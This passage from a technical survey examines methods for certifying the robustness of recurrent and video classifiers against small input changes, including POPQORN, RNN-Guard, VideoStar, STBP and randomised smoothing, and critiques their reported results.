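Σₖ (Aₖx⁰ₖ + ε‖Aₖ‖_q) + B, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

A lower bound follows in the same way. POPQORN then searches for the largest ε at which the correct class's lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound of every other class.

Ko and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with each image cut into 4, 7 or 14 slices that the network reads in order. The table shows averages for networks with 32 hidden units, with a limit on how much any pixel value can change.

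| Network | Slices | Certified change | Change needed by an attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.256 | 13 |
| Plain | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.242 | 19 |
| Plain | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.289 | 35 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.255 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.264 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.315 | 32 |

The limit applies to each pixel value, so the attacker has the same choices whatever the number of slices. The networks with more slices were no easier to attack, but the change that POPQORN could certify fell by half or more. This suggests that most of the fall comes from errors building up in the enclosure, though the attack could also have been too weak on the longer sequences to reveal a real loss of robustness.

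POPQORN can also certify a single frame while the others stay fixed. Ko and colleagues did this for digits stored as a series of pen movements, and found that later movements tolerated larger changes than earlier ones. They attribute this to each point's position affecting only the points after it. That may be right, and it fits Wei and colleagues' finding that attacks on recurrent networks concentrate on early frames. But the enclosure error from an early frame also passes through more steps, which would lower its certified limit even if the network were equally sensitive to every frame.

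The method was slow. On 16 graphics processors, certifying 1,000 inputs took about four hours for LSTMs with four frames and a day for LSTMs with 14 frames.

Two faster or tighter methods followed in 2021. Cert-RNN passes zonotopes forward through the network. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), its bounds are tighter than POPQORN's and it runs at least 19 times faster. Prover is a polyhedral method, which gives each neuron numerical bounds, and linear bounds in terms of the previous layer. To find bounding planes for the gate products, it samples points on the surface and minimises each plane's total distance to them. A plane that lies above all the sampled points might still cut through the surface between them, so Prover checks for this and shifts the plane if necessary.

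### RNN-Guard and the claim to be first

POPQORN's formula contains a term ε‖Aₖ‖_q for every frame k, so it covers an attacker who changes all the frames at once. In the POPQORN paper, Ko and colleagues also say that they let the perturbation apply equally to all frames, like noise in a camera. They also ran one-frame tests, but the MNIST results in the table are for all frames. The formula therefore doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' treatment of POPQORN as a method for one-frame attacks, or their claim that RNN-Guard is the first certified defence against multi-frame attacks. RNN-Guard may still be the first method to train recurrent networks for this kind of certificate.

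RNN-Guard's main technical contribution is a tighter set called InterZono, the intersection of two zonotopes. For tanh between 0 and 2, the band's upper line reaches 0.48 × 2 + 0.285 = 1.245 at x = 2, although tanh never exceeds 0.964 in that range. InterZono keeps the band, which preserves the connections between values, and intersects it with a plain box with the correct range. For each value, it uses the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds. The next step starts from a narrower range, so its lines fit more closely.

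InterZono raised certified accuracy from 6.80% to 14.81% for an LSTM with 32 hidden units that classifies film reviews. Zhang and colleagues highlight this 2.18-fold gain, which is the best case. For GRUs, the gain was about one percentage point or less. Running times hardly changed on the film reviews but rose by up to about a fifth or a quarter on a larger set of business reviews.

The frames in these tests are word embeddings, lists of 50 or 300 numbers that represent words, and the attacker may change each number slightly. A changed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word, so the certificate doesn't cover swapping one word for another unless their embeddings are very close. It is even less informative about images, where each frame has many more values.

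### Training a network for its certificate

RNN-Guard can also train a network. It computes the enclosure for each example, finds the largest loss inside it and adjusts the weights to reduce a mixture of this loss and the ordinary one. The table shows the results on film reviews for networks with 32 hidden units, when each number can change by up to 0.03. The adaptive attack searches for the combination of algorithm, settings and loss that works best against each network.

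| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under the adaptive attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ordinary training | 75.0% | 26.5% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Plain, adversarial training | 73.4% | 67.0% | 29.5% | 49.8% |
| Plain, RNN-Guard | 67.6% | 65.7% | 61.4% | 65.3% |
| LSTM, ordinary training | 75.2% | 44.7% | 30.3% | 0.4% |
| LSTM, adversarial training | 76.0% | 62.1% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
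| LSTM, RNN-Guard | 73.9% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 65.3% |

Zhang and colleagues report that RNN-Guard's certified accuracy was 15.47 to 67.65 points higher than that of other training methods. Part of this advantage is to be expected, because RNN-Guard trains on the same enclosure that is used to compute certified accuracy. The LSTM with adversarial training may be much more robust than its certified accuracy of 0.7% suggests, since it withstood the adaptive attack on 46.9% of the reviews. The other certified methods were also trained only against one-frame attacks, so a version of POPQORN trained on all frames would have been a fairer comparison.

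The last two columns contain a more serious problem. Accuracy under attack can't be lower than certified accuracy on the same inputs, yet for the LSTM trained with RNN-Guard it is 8.5 points lower. For a plain network that detects toxic comments, also trained with RNN-Guard, the figures are 36.6% under attack and 76.4% certified. Zhang and colleagues give the same ε for both measurements on the film reviews. The attack may have used different inputs or exceeded the limit; otherwise, some certificates must be wrong. The results under PGD don't have this problem, but PGD is the weaker attack. The certified accuracies are hard to rely on until somebody explains the difference.

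Training also takes much longer. One pass through the film reviews took the LSTM almost an hour, compared with nine seconds for ordinary training.

### Star sets for sound and other time series

A star set generalises the zonotope. It consists of all points c + α₁v₁ + … + α_mv_m whose coefficients satisfy a list of linear conditions, Cα ≤ d. If the only conditions are −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1, the star is a zonotope. Further conditions, such as α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, can exclude corners of the zonotope that the network's values never reach. VideoStar, a verifier for video classifiers, uses the same kind of set.

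Pal and Johnson extended a star-set tool called NNV to LSTMs that classify sound, including recordings of Japanese vowels. They verified two LSTMs and one network with convolutional layers before an LSTM. Their work builds on earlier star-set methods for plain recurrent networks and for convolutional networks that analyse time series from machines.

Pal and Johnson consider four kinds of perturbation, in which the attacker changes one sound feature or all of them, at one time step or at every step. Each change is limited to a percentage of the feature's actual value, so a feature with the value zero can't change. A recording counts as robust if the lower bound for the correct class is at least as high as the upper bound for every other class. They suggest that the share of robust test recordings can indicate robustness across the whole input space. This is at best an estimate, because each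 proof covers only the neighbourhood of one recording.

A verifier can handle recordings of different lengths by passing each recording's set through as many steps as the recording has. This gives a proof for that recording at that length, but the proof doesn't cover dropped frames because the number of steps is fixed. Each shortened sequence would need its own certificate, so covering the loss of any four frames out of 45 would require 148,995 certificates. Methods that delete frames at random don't need to try every combination.

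### Tighter planes and longer sequences

Recent methods use more computation where the enclosure is loosest. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) improves the planes for LSTM gates. Prover fits the upper and lower planes separately, while the paper's verifier, DeepPrism, chooses them together by minimising a weighted sum of their gap at the centre and their tilt. The volume between the planes is the area of the base times the gap at the centre. In the example with σ(x)·tanh(y), that is 4 × 0.354, or about 1.4.

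The table shows the percentage of MNIST inputs verified at ε = 0.012.

| Frames | Hidden units | LSTM layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

Verification was harder for all three methods with more frames or layers, as one would expect if errors build up. It was easier with more hidden units, possibly because the larger networks separate the classes by a wider margin.

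DeepPrism's advantage over Prover almost disappears on speech. With quiet noise, DeepPrism verified 46% of a set of spoken commands and Prover verified 44%. With noise 20 decibels louder, both verified 3%. The comparison with RNN-Guard is less reliable because its results on spoken digits and on film reviews are identical at five successive noise levels (51, 39, 27, 11 and 0%), which looks like a copying error.

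Lin and colleagues tighten the enclosure further by dividing the base of each surface into parts, fitting planes to each part and searching for the best mixture of planes. For a two-layer LSTM with four frames at ε = 0.020, they verified 18% of inputs with the base divided into two triangles and 64% with it divided into 16 rectangles, which took a little under three times as long. At ε = 0.005, they verified 97% with every division they tried.

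Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, handle longer sequences by splitting neurons. Many of their networks use ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a neuron's input can range from −0.04 to 0.09, the verifier needs a band 0.028 high to cover the kink at zero. Splitting the neuron means treating negative and positive inputs as separate cases. ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the verifier no longer needs the band. The certificate holds only if both cases pass.

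In an example from Lin and Hong, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and a rival at most 0.21, so the first attempt at a proof fails. After the split, the correct class scores at least 0.23 and the rival at most 0.19 in one case, and at least 0.27 and at most 0.17 in the other, so the proof succeeds. Splitting k neurons creates up to 2ᵏ cases, so the method splits only those that seem to affect the result most. It handles the early time steps first, because tighter bounds there tighten the bounds at every later step.

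Lin and Hong tested 50 inputs per network. They raised ε, the ℓ2 limit on the change at each step, from 0.005 towards 0.1 until a verifier based on POPQORN failed, and then tried splitting at that value. For small photographs cut into eight steps and a ReLU network with 128 hidden units, splitting proved robustness for 25 of the 50 inputs. With 32 steps, it succeeded for four. For digits drawn in 45 pen movements, it succeeded for six inputs with ReLU and one with tanh. For LSTMs with seven steps, it succeeded for between 8 and 15 inputs, depending on the hidden size.

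These counts are not certified accuracies, because Lin and Hong didn't check whether the original predictions were right. A rescued proof may show only that a wrong label stays the same. A rescue may also extend the certified limit by as little as 0.001, the step size for ε. The 45-step result shows that splitting can still help at that length, but not that large perturbations are safe.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, take a different approach, which bounds how strongly the whole network can amplify a change. They unroll a plain recurrent network and compute a number L such that

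‖f(v₂) − f(v₁)‖₂ ≤ L‖v₂ − v₁‖₂

for any two inputs v₁ and v₂. If a classifier had L = 2 and the correct class led by 1, no perturbation with a total ℓ2 size below 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.35 could change its label, however the attacker spread it over the frames. Each v also includes the initial hidden state, so the bound covers errors in the network's starting memory as well as in its inputs.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer's test network predicts liquid levels in a system of tanks. L was about 1% above the strongest amplification they could find by sampling and searching for short sequences, and about 30% above it for longer ones. The true maximum lies between L and the amplification they found, so the bound is fairly tight. But they trained the network to be stable. In a network that amplifies changes from step to step, L can grow without limit as the sequence gets longer, and the change it certifies then shrinks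 towards zero.

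## What can be proved about networks that classify video?

Verifiers can prove that a small network's label for a short clip stays the same when each pixel value changes by at most one to three of the 255 brightness steps. In one test, the verifier VideoStar certified 57% of traffic-sign clips at three steps and took about 17 minutes per clip. Faster methods either cover only attacks that make the same change in every frame or give a guarantee that allows exceptions. None of the methods below has certified a full-size action classifier against arbitrary pixel changes of up to eight steps (8/255), the limit common in attack studies.

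### Proofs about movement

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) certified a CNN combined with an LSTM on UCF101. The attacker changes the optical flow (the estimated movement between frames) instead of the pixels. The method applies the changed flows to the original frames to make a new video for the network to label.

The aim is to find the maximum safe radius, the distance from the original video's flows to the nearest ones that change the label:

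R = min ‖P(v′) − P(v)‖ₚ, over all videos v′ with a different label,

where P(v) is the sequence of flows in the video v. If R is 100, every change smaller than 100 is safe and some change of size 100 is not.

There are infinitely many possible changes, so the method tests only those on a grid, where each flow value moves up or down in steps of τ. This is enough if the network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit to how much its scores can change for a given size of change in the flow. Suppose that at one grid point the correct class scores 3 higher than any other, and that a change of size 1 can lower its score by at most 2 and raise any other class's score by at most 1. Then no change smaller than 3/(2 + 1) = 1 from that grid point can alter the label, so testing it covers all changes within that distance. Near the decision boundary the lead is small, so the grid has to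 be much finer.

If R_grid is the safe radius on the grid and w is the grid width, then

R_grid − w/2 ≤ R ≤ R_grid.

The width is τ for the ℓ∞ norm and τ√D for the ℓ2 norm, where D is the number of values that can change.

Wu and Kwiatkowska describe the search on the grid as a game. One player chooses a flow, and the other chooses which values in it to raise or lower by τ. They take turns until the label changes or the total change exceeds a limit. The players cooperate to get a wrong label with the smallest total change, so the game is a way to arrange the possible changes in a tree.

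The tree is far too large to search completely, so the method computes an upper and a lower bound on R_grid. A gradient search looks for adversarial examples, and the distance to any it finds is an upper bound. For the lower bound, a search algorithm called A* always extends the branch with the smallest estimated total distance. The estimate must never exceed the true distance, so that A* can't miss a shorter route to a wrong label. The smallest estimate among the branches not yet extended is then a lower bound.

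For a UCF101 video of a hammer throw, the upper bound on the radius was 5,670 in ℓ2 norm after 20 iterations. At that distance, the network labelled the perturbed video "front crawl" with 99.86% confidence. The lower bound reached 53 after 1,000 iterations. The true radius could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of 107.

Wu and Kwiatkowska say that every change below the lower bound is safe, including changes between grid points. But by their error bound, half a grid width must first be subtracted from the lower bound. For a single flow of 224×224 positions, √D is 224, so a step of τ = 0.5 would give a half-width of 56, which is more than the lower bound of 53. The Lipschitz condition also applies to distances between videos, while the grid measures distances between flows. Converting between the two depends on the algorithm that estimates the flow, and Wu and Kwiatkowska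 don't work out the conversion.

We also can't infer much about ordinary pixel attacks from a certificate for changes in flow. When Wu and Kwiatkowska brightened a frame, its flow hardly changed, so they had to compute separate bounds for brightness. The method is slow too. Computing the gradients for the upper bound took about 30 minutes per frame, or eight hours for 16 frames, and a single update of the lower bound could take hours once the tree had grown. They report bounds for example videos but not a certified accuracy for the dataset.

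### Enclosing a whole set of videos

*Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks* (Sasaki, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) introduced VideoStar, a method that certifies robustness to changes in the pixels themselves. The verification toolbox NNV3 now includes it under the name VolumeStar. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the allowed videos with a star set, the kind of set that Pal and Johnson used for sound. The set's anchor is the original video, and each generator is an array of the same size that describes one direction in which the video may change. Linear conditions on the generators' coefficients α, such as −ε ≤ αᵢ ≤ ε, limit the size of the changes.

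For example, if a video has two frames of one pixel each, with values 0.5 and 0.6, the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) let the attacker change the frames independently. If the only generator is (1, 1), the attacker must change both frames by the same amount.

A convolution is linear, so the verifier can apply it to the anchor and to each generator separately. The conditions on α don't change, as VeriVITAL's toolbox documentation explains for single images (*ImageStar & VolumeStar*). Average pooling works the same way. Both steps are exact, so any error comes from layers that aren't linear, chiefly ReLU.

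Before each ReLU layer, the verifier needs to know the range of each neuron's input z. It gets this from two linear programs, which find the largest and smallest value of a linear expression under linear conditions. A layer with 10,000 neurons can therefore need 20,000 linear programs. Only neurons where z can have either sign cause difficulty. The exact method splits the set in two at each of them, much as Lin and Hong do, which can double the work every time. The approximate method instead adds a new coefficient β for the neuron's output and encloses the ReLU curve in a triangle:

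β ≥ 0, β ≥ z, β ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where l and u are the lowest and highest possible values of z. For a range from −0.04 to 0.06, β can be as high as 0.024 when z = 0, although the true output is 0.

The main published test used GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs. Each 16-frame video repeats one photograph with small shifts and distortions that imitate camera movement. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, quote the results for a faster, relaxed version of VideoStar on 215 samples:

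| Largest change per pixel value | Verified | Average time per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 91.2% | 222 seconds |
| 2/255 | 74.9% | 460 seconds |
| 3/255 | 57.2% | 1,044 seconds |

The percentages correspond to 196, 161 and 123 samples. With a wider range of changes, more neurons can vary in sign, which probably explains why the success rate falls and the time rises.

Tumlin and colleagues ran a smaller test on four-frame videos of handwritten digits. VolumeStar verified seven of ten videos at each of the same three limits, in 35 to 38 seconds on average, and couldn't decide the other three. With ten samples, the true share of such videos that it can verify could be from about 35% to 93%.

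Tumlin and colleagues say that VolumeStar supports networks such as C3D and I3D, but a proof might not finish even when a network's layers are supported. If the attacker can independently change each of the 2.4 million values in an ordinary 16-frame clip, the set needs one generator per value, each as large as the clip. Stored in full at four bytes per value, the generators would take up about 23 terabytes. They acknowledge that more frames and larger pictures require more memory and time. NNV3 also can't yet handle attention, which rules out video transformers.

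### A guarantee that allows exceptions

NNV3 has a probabilistic mode for networks that are too large for a full proof. It samples random changes, trains a simpler model to imitate the network, and measures how much the two models' outputs differ on further random changes. It then expands the simpler model's set of reachable outputs enough to cover these differences.

Tumlin and colleagues tested this mode on TinyYOLO, which detects objects in still images, so the test doesn't show how well the mode works on video. They checked three of the 72 properties in a public benchmark, and all three passed in about two minutes each.

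The guarantee is that, with at least 99.9% confidence, a new random change has at least a 99.9% chance of giving an output inside the set. Each property needed 9,230 samples, which is consistent with a rule that ignores the single worst sample. If more than 0.1% of changes led outside the set, the chance that at most one of 9,230 samples did so would be just under 0.1%.

VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* describes the properties as holding "with high probability under a given distribution". An attacker doesn't pick changes at random from that distribution, and the remaining 0.1% may contain the ones they are looking for. The mode is therefore better suited to sensor noise than to attacks. Randomised smoothing also relies on random samples, but its certificates cover every change within a given radius, apart from a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

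### When linked frames change together

Varghese and colleagues make verification easier by restricting the attacker. In their method, Spatio-Temporal Bound Propagation (STBP), the attacker has to make the same change in linked frames, like the change a sticker on a road sign might cause. The attacker may also be unable to change some pixels.

Suppose a filter in the first layer has weights 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2 for the same pixel in three successive frames. An attacker who can change each frame independently by up to ε can raise the first and third values and lower the second, which moves the output by (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2)ε = 1.1ε. If all three frames must change by the same amount, the effects partly cancel, and the output moves by at most (0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2)ε = 0.3ε.

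The general formula adds up the weights that belong to the same change before taking absolute values. For output j of the first layer, the exact range is

zⱼ ± Σᵣ εᵣ|aⱼᵣ|,

where zⱼ is the clean value, εᵣ is the limit on change r, and aⱼᵣ is the sum of the weights on all input values that change r affects.

The restriction helps only if some weights have opposite signs, as in a filter that compares frames. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the output could move by 1.1ε with or without the restriction. In a test on a network for short videos of handwritten digits, the first-layer ranges were about 1.2 times narrower than with IBP, a much smaller gain than in the example. The ranges in later layers were 1.16 to 1.23 times narrower.

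A zonotope or a star set with one generator per shared change would give the same first-layer range, because both are exact for linear layers. Varghese and colleagues' claim that their formula is tighter than a zonotope holds only if the zonotope treats every pixel as independent. STBP's advantage is speed, because it needs no linear programs.

After the first layer, STBP has three ways to continue:

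- STBP-IBP passes intervals through the remaining layers.
- STBP-Lipschitz multiplies the largest half-width of the first-layer ranges by L√d, where L limits how strongly the remaining layers can amplify a change and d is the number of first-layer outputs.
- STBP-LJ encloses the first-layer ranges in an ellipsoid, runs the rest of the network on random points from its surface, and records the highest and lowest outputs.

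The first two are sound. STBP-LJ gives only an estimate, because the worst point may not be in the sample.

The assumption of shared changes covers some dangerous attacks, such as the static perturbations that Hwang and colleagues used against I3D. But it excludes colour flicker and any perturbation optimised separately for each frame. It also fits moving objects poorly, because a sticker on a passing car covers different pixels in each frame. The general formula can link any pixels, but the faster version that Varghese and colleagues describe sums a filter's weights over time at one position, so it applies only if the change stays at the same position.

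### Results on UCF-101 and ST-Bench

Varghese and colleagues also released ST-Bench, a benchmark of driving and action videos. An object detector finds and tracks the objects in each video, and the attacker may change only pixels inside their bounding boxes.

Their small UCF-101 network has two convolutional and three fully connected layers. A version for all 101 classes, using frames of 256×342 pixels, was only 50.8% accurate. For verification, they reduced the frames to 32×32 pixels and kept five classes, which raised accuracy to 74.4%. The table shows certified accuracy on 500 clips of 30 frames. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the inner layers and then works backwards from the output, much as POPQORN does.

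| ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP | STBP-Lipschitz, whole frame | STBP-Lipschitz, patch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.6% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 2.1% | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| 0.0001 | 20.0% | 49.9% | 48.6% | 61.9% |
| 0.00001 | 26.4% | 63.5% | 67.3% | 71.8% |

STBP-Lipschitz took about half a second per clip for the whole frame and a third of a second for a patch. CROWN-IBP took 0.27 seconds.

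The paper's main comparison is between CROWN-IBP and STBP restricted to a patch. Varghese and colleagues never say that CROWN-IBP had the same restriction, and the column headings suggest that it didn't. The restriction would be easy to apply to CROWN-IBP by giving every pixel outside the patch a range of zero width. At ε = 0.0001, STBP's 12-point lead disappears without the patch restriction, so the lead seems to come from having a smaller set of changes to cover. At ε = 0.001, STBP certifies far more clips than CROWN-IBP with or without the restriction. That lead looks more reliable, though part of it may come from assuming shared changes.

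The main claim is a certified accuracy up to 1.7 times that of IBP "under identical perturbation budgets". The budgets have the same ε, but they may differ in which pixels can change and whether the frames can change independently.

A share of 500 clips has to be a multiple of 0.2%, but most of the UCF-101 percentages aren't, possibly because they are averages over several runs or batches. The text also describes an improvement from 49.32% to 77.05% on handwritten digits that isn't in any of the results tables.

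The driving results look much better. On a three-way steering task using the Udacity dataset, STBP with patches certified 84.2% of the clips at ε = 0.01, which is every clip the network had labelled correctly. Without the patch restriction, it certified none. These figures would be more informative if the paper gave the share of clips with the most common steering label, because a network that always gave that label would have certified accuracy equal to its clean accuracy at any ε.

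### STBP against VideoStar

Varghese and colleagues also compared STBP with the published VideoStar results on traffic signs.

| Largest change per pixel value | VideoStar | STBP-LJ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 91.2%, 222 seconds | 99.98%, 0.10 seconds |
| 2/255 | 74.9%, 460 seconds | 93.1%, 0.13 seconds |
| 3/255 | 57.2%, 1,044 seconds | 91.2%, 0.17 seconds |

STBP-LJ is the unsound variant, so its percentages don't measure how many cases were proved. Sampling can miss the worst case by a wide margin. For example, if the output is an equally weighted sum of 10,000 first-layer values, the largest shift found at 75 random points, the number used in the test on digits, would typically be only 2.4% of the largest possible shift.

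More samples would help, but even a complete search of the ellipsoid's surface wouldn't guarantee a correct answer. The paper's proof assumes that a continuous function always reaches its highest and lowest values on the surface, which is false for ReLU networks in general. For example, −ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals −|z|, which has its maximum in the middle, at z = 0.

Neither 99.98% nor 93.1% is possible with 215 samples. The closest possible values are 99.5% (214 samples) and 100% (215) for the first figure, and 93.0% (200) and 93.5% (201) for the second.

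The networks also differ. STBP's network was 71.2% accurate on clean videos, while VideoStar's had a reported accuracy of 87.5% on still images. If the verified percentages are shares of correctly labelled videos, STBP verified about 71% of all videos and VideoStar about 80% at 1/255, and both verified about 66% at 2/255. STBP may also have had an easier task, because Varghese and colleagues attribute its speed to the assumption that all frames change together.

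STBP is much faster than VideoStar, and different hardware can't explain a factor of more than 2,000. But the comparison doesn't show that STBP can prove more. Showing that would require results for STBP-IBP or STBP-Lipschitz on the same network and the same set of changes.

### How far the proofs are from 8/255

We need to know the scale of the pixel values to compare these budgets with those used in attacks. VideoStar's limits of 1/255 to 3/255 suggest a scale from 0 to 1, and an example in VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging* also keeps values in that range.

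The scale for STBP is less clear. Varghese and colleagues don't state it, and they tested ε up to 3 on the handwritten digits, which would make no sense if the values ran from 0 to 1. If the UCF-101 values do run from 0 to 1, the certified budgets are as follows:

| Test | Clip | Budget in brightness steps | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoStar, traffic signs | 16 frames | 3 | 57.2% |
| VolumeStar, digits | 4 frames | 3 | 7 of 10 |
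| STBP-Lipschitz, UCF-101, whole frame | 30 frames | 2.6 | 7.3% |
| STBP-Lipschitz, UCF-101, whole frame | 30 frames | 0.26 | 18.4% |

Many systems also divide pixel values by their standard deviation, which is about a quarter of the full range. In that case, STBP's 2.6 steps would shrink to about 0.6.

An attacker's usual budget is thus about three times the largest budget used to test VideoStar, and about 31 times the budget at which STBP certified 18.4% of clips. A budget of 0.26 steps is smaller than the smallest change an ordinary video file can store. It can still matter after resizing, because each pixel in a 32×32 frame averages about 75 pixels of the original video, so changing one original pixel by a full step changes the average by only 0.013 steps.

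Varghese and colleagues attribute their small budgets partly to the number of frames and partly to the attacker, whom they call "strictly more powerful" because the changes are correlated. The second reason is wrong because every shared change is also an allowed independent change, so correlation leaves the attacker fewer options. The number of frames isn't a reason either when changes are fully shared, because extra frames then give the attacker no extra values to choose.

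A better explanation for part of the gap is that most networks actually fail at these budgets. In Kinfu and Vidal's tests, an undefended 3D network kept only 2.7% accuracy on UCF101 at 4/255, so no sound verifier could have certified a higher accuracy. Tighter bounds can't help where an attack succeeds, so larger certificates would also require more robust networks. RNN-Guard trains recurrent networks for this purpose, and Varghese and colleagues suggest doing the same with STBP.

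Verification at 8/255 is possible in principle, at least for simple images. Tumlin and colleagues verified all 25 handwritten digits they tried at that budget, on a small image network with eight layers.

### Rotations and camera movement

Larger networks become feasible to validate when the attacker controls only a few settings, such as an angle of rotation and a zoom factor. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, used this approach on 3D networks for Kinetics and UCF101, and on image networks as large as ResNet-152. They say it is the first such validation of large 3D video networks.

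Their method, H²V, uses a Hilbert curve, a line that winds through the whole space of settings. This turns a search over several settings into a search along one line. The method also assumes that the margin m, the correct class's lead, can't change too fast along the line:

|m(s) − m(t)| ≤ H|s − t|^(1/N),

where s and t are positions on the line, N is the number of settings, and H is the Hölder constant.

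Suppose there are two settings, H is 4, and the margin is 0.5 at two tested positions 0.01 apart. Every point between them is within 0.005 of a tested position, so the margin can fall by at most 4 × √0.005 ≈ 0.28. It stays above 0.2, so the whole stretch is safe. If H were really 8, the margin could fall by 0.57, and the same tests would not prove that the stretch is safe.

H²V estimates H as it runs, so a result can be wrong if the estimate is too low. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio identify conditions under which the method is sound. Outside those conditions, they use rules of thumb to reduce the risk of error. They found no incorrect results on two sets of benchmarks, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that a result for a new network or video will be correct.

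The method also can't extend to arbitrary pixel changes, which would need a separate setting for each of a clip's 2.4 million pixel values. If H is 4 and the margin is 0.25 everywhere, evenly spaced tests would need about 130 positions for two settings, 2,000 for three and 8 million for six.

Robustness can be hard to prove even when a change has few settings. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) examines how camera movement changes single images. When the camera rolled by up to five degrees, the verifier certified 61% of cases for handwritten digits and 69% for CIFAR-10. It certified no traffic-sign cases, either for this movement or for the five others tested. The paper presents this as further evidence that the traffic-sign networks aren't robust. However, the verifier ran out of time on 178 of the traffic-sign cases, so some of those networks' predictions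 may be robust even though this wasn't proved.

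## What can be proved by random sampling, and does it cover dropped frames?

Random sampling can prove that a model's label stays the same when frames are dropped, and the proof works for networks of any size. Few such certificates exist for video so far. One team certified emotion recognition on short videos with sound against an attacker who deletes ten image frames and ten slices of audio. A more general method covers deleted, inserted and replaced elements of a sequence, but its inventors tested it on malicious software rather than video. The best-known version of random sampling adds noise to the pixels, which covers small pixel changes but not the loss of a frame.

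All of these are forms of randomised smoothing. The system makes many randomly altered copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the label with the most votes. A proof then bounds how far an attacker can shift the vote. The proof treats the network as a black box, so the number and type of layers don't matter. But the system has to run the network 100 to 100,000 times per input, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance. Hwang and colleagues' shuffling defence also combines predictions from random versions of a clip, but without a proof of this kind.

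### Gaussian noise and the certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add independent noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network gives label A to a share pA of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share pB, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

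can change the winning label. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

To see why, picture the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the input. An attacker who adds δ moves the whole cloud by ‖δ‖₂. The proof uses only the vote shares, so it has to assume the least favourable network that would produce them. That network has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the cloud moves straight towards it. Measured in units of σ, the boundary is Φ⁻¹(pA) away from the original centre, and the attack brings the centre closer by ‖δ‖₂/σ. Label A therefore keeps at least

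Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

of the votes. By the same argument, the runner-up gets at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). Setting the two equal and solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives R.

With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the network, because for any perturbation larger than R, some network with the same vote shares would change its label.

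In practice the system has to estimate pA from a limited number of copies, which caps the radius R. If all of 1,000 copies get label A and the permitted chance of error is 0.001%, the system can only conclude that pA is at least 98.9%, so R can't exceed about 2.3σ. Using 100 times as many copies raises the cap only 1.6 times, to about 3.7σ.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. A 2023 result, cited in *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), raised the figure at radius 0.5 to 71%.

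### What a radius of 1 means for a clip

The radius limits the total change to the clip, and the attacker can divide that total among the frames. If R = 1 and the clip has 16 frames, the attacker may make a change of size 1 in one frame or 0.25 in each, because √(16 × 0.25²) = 1. The last column below shows the change to each value if the change is spread evenly over all the values in a 224×224 frame.

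| Frames changed | ℓ2 change in each | Change per value, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

To cover a change of 8/255 to every value of such a clip, a guarantee would need a radius of 48.7. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, the noise level σ would have to be about 13 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would hide nearly everything in the video.

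Extra frames could help in principle. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures remain recognisable under stronger noise because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. Neighbouring frames also repeat much of the same information. Averaging 16 identical frames cuts the noise to a quarter, so a network that averaged frames could tolerate four times the σ and get four times the radius. The attacker's limit per frame would then be the same as for a single photograph.

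A radius of this size doesn't cover a dropped frame, even if a copy of the previous frame takes its place. Suppose a camera films a parked car, and the only change between frames is sensor noise that moves each pixel value by one brightness step. Replacing a frame with a copy of the previous one then changes the input by an ℓ2 distance of 388/255, or about 1.5.

### Smoothing a full-size video network

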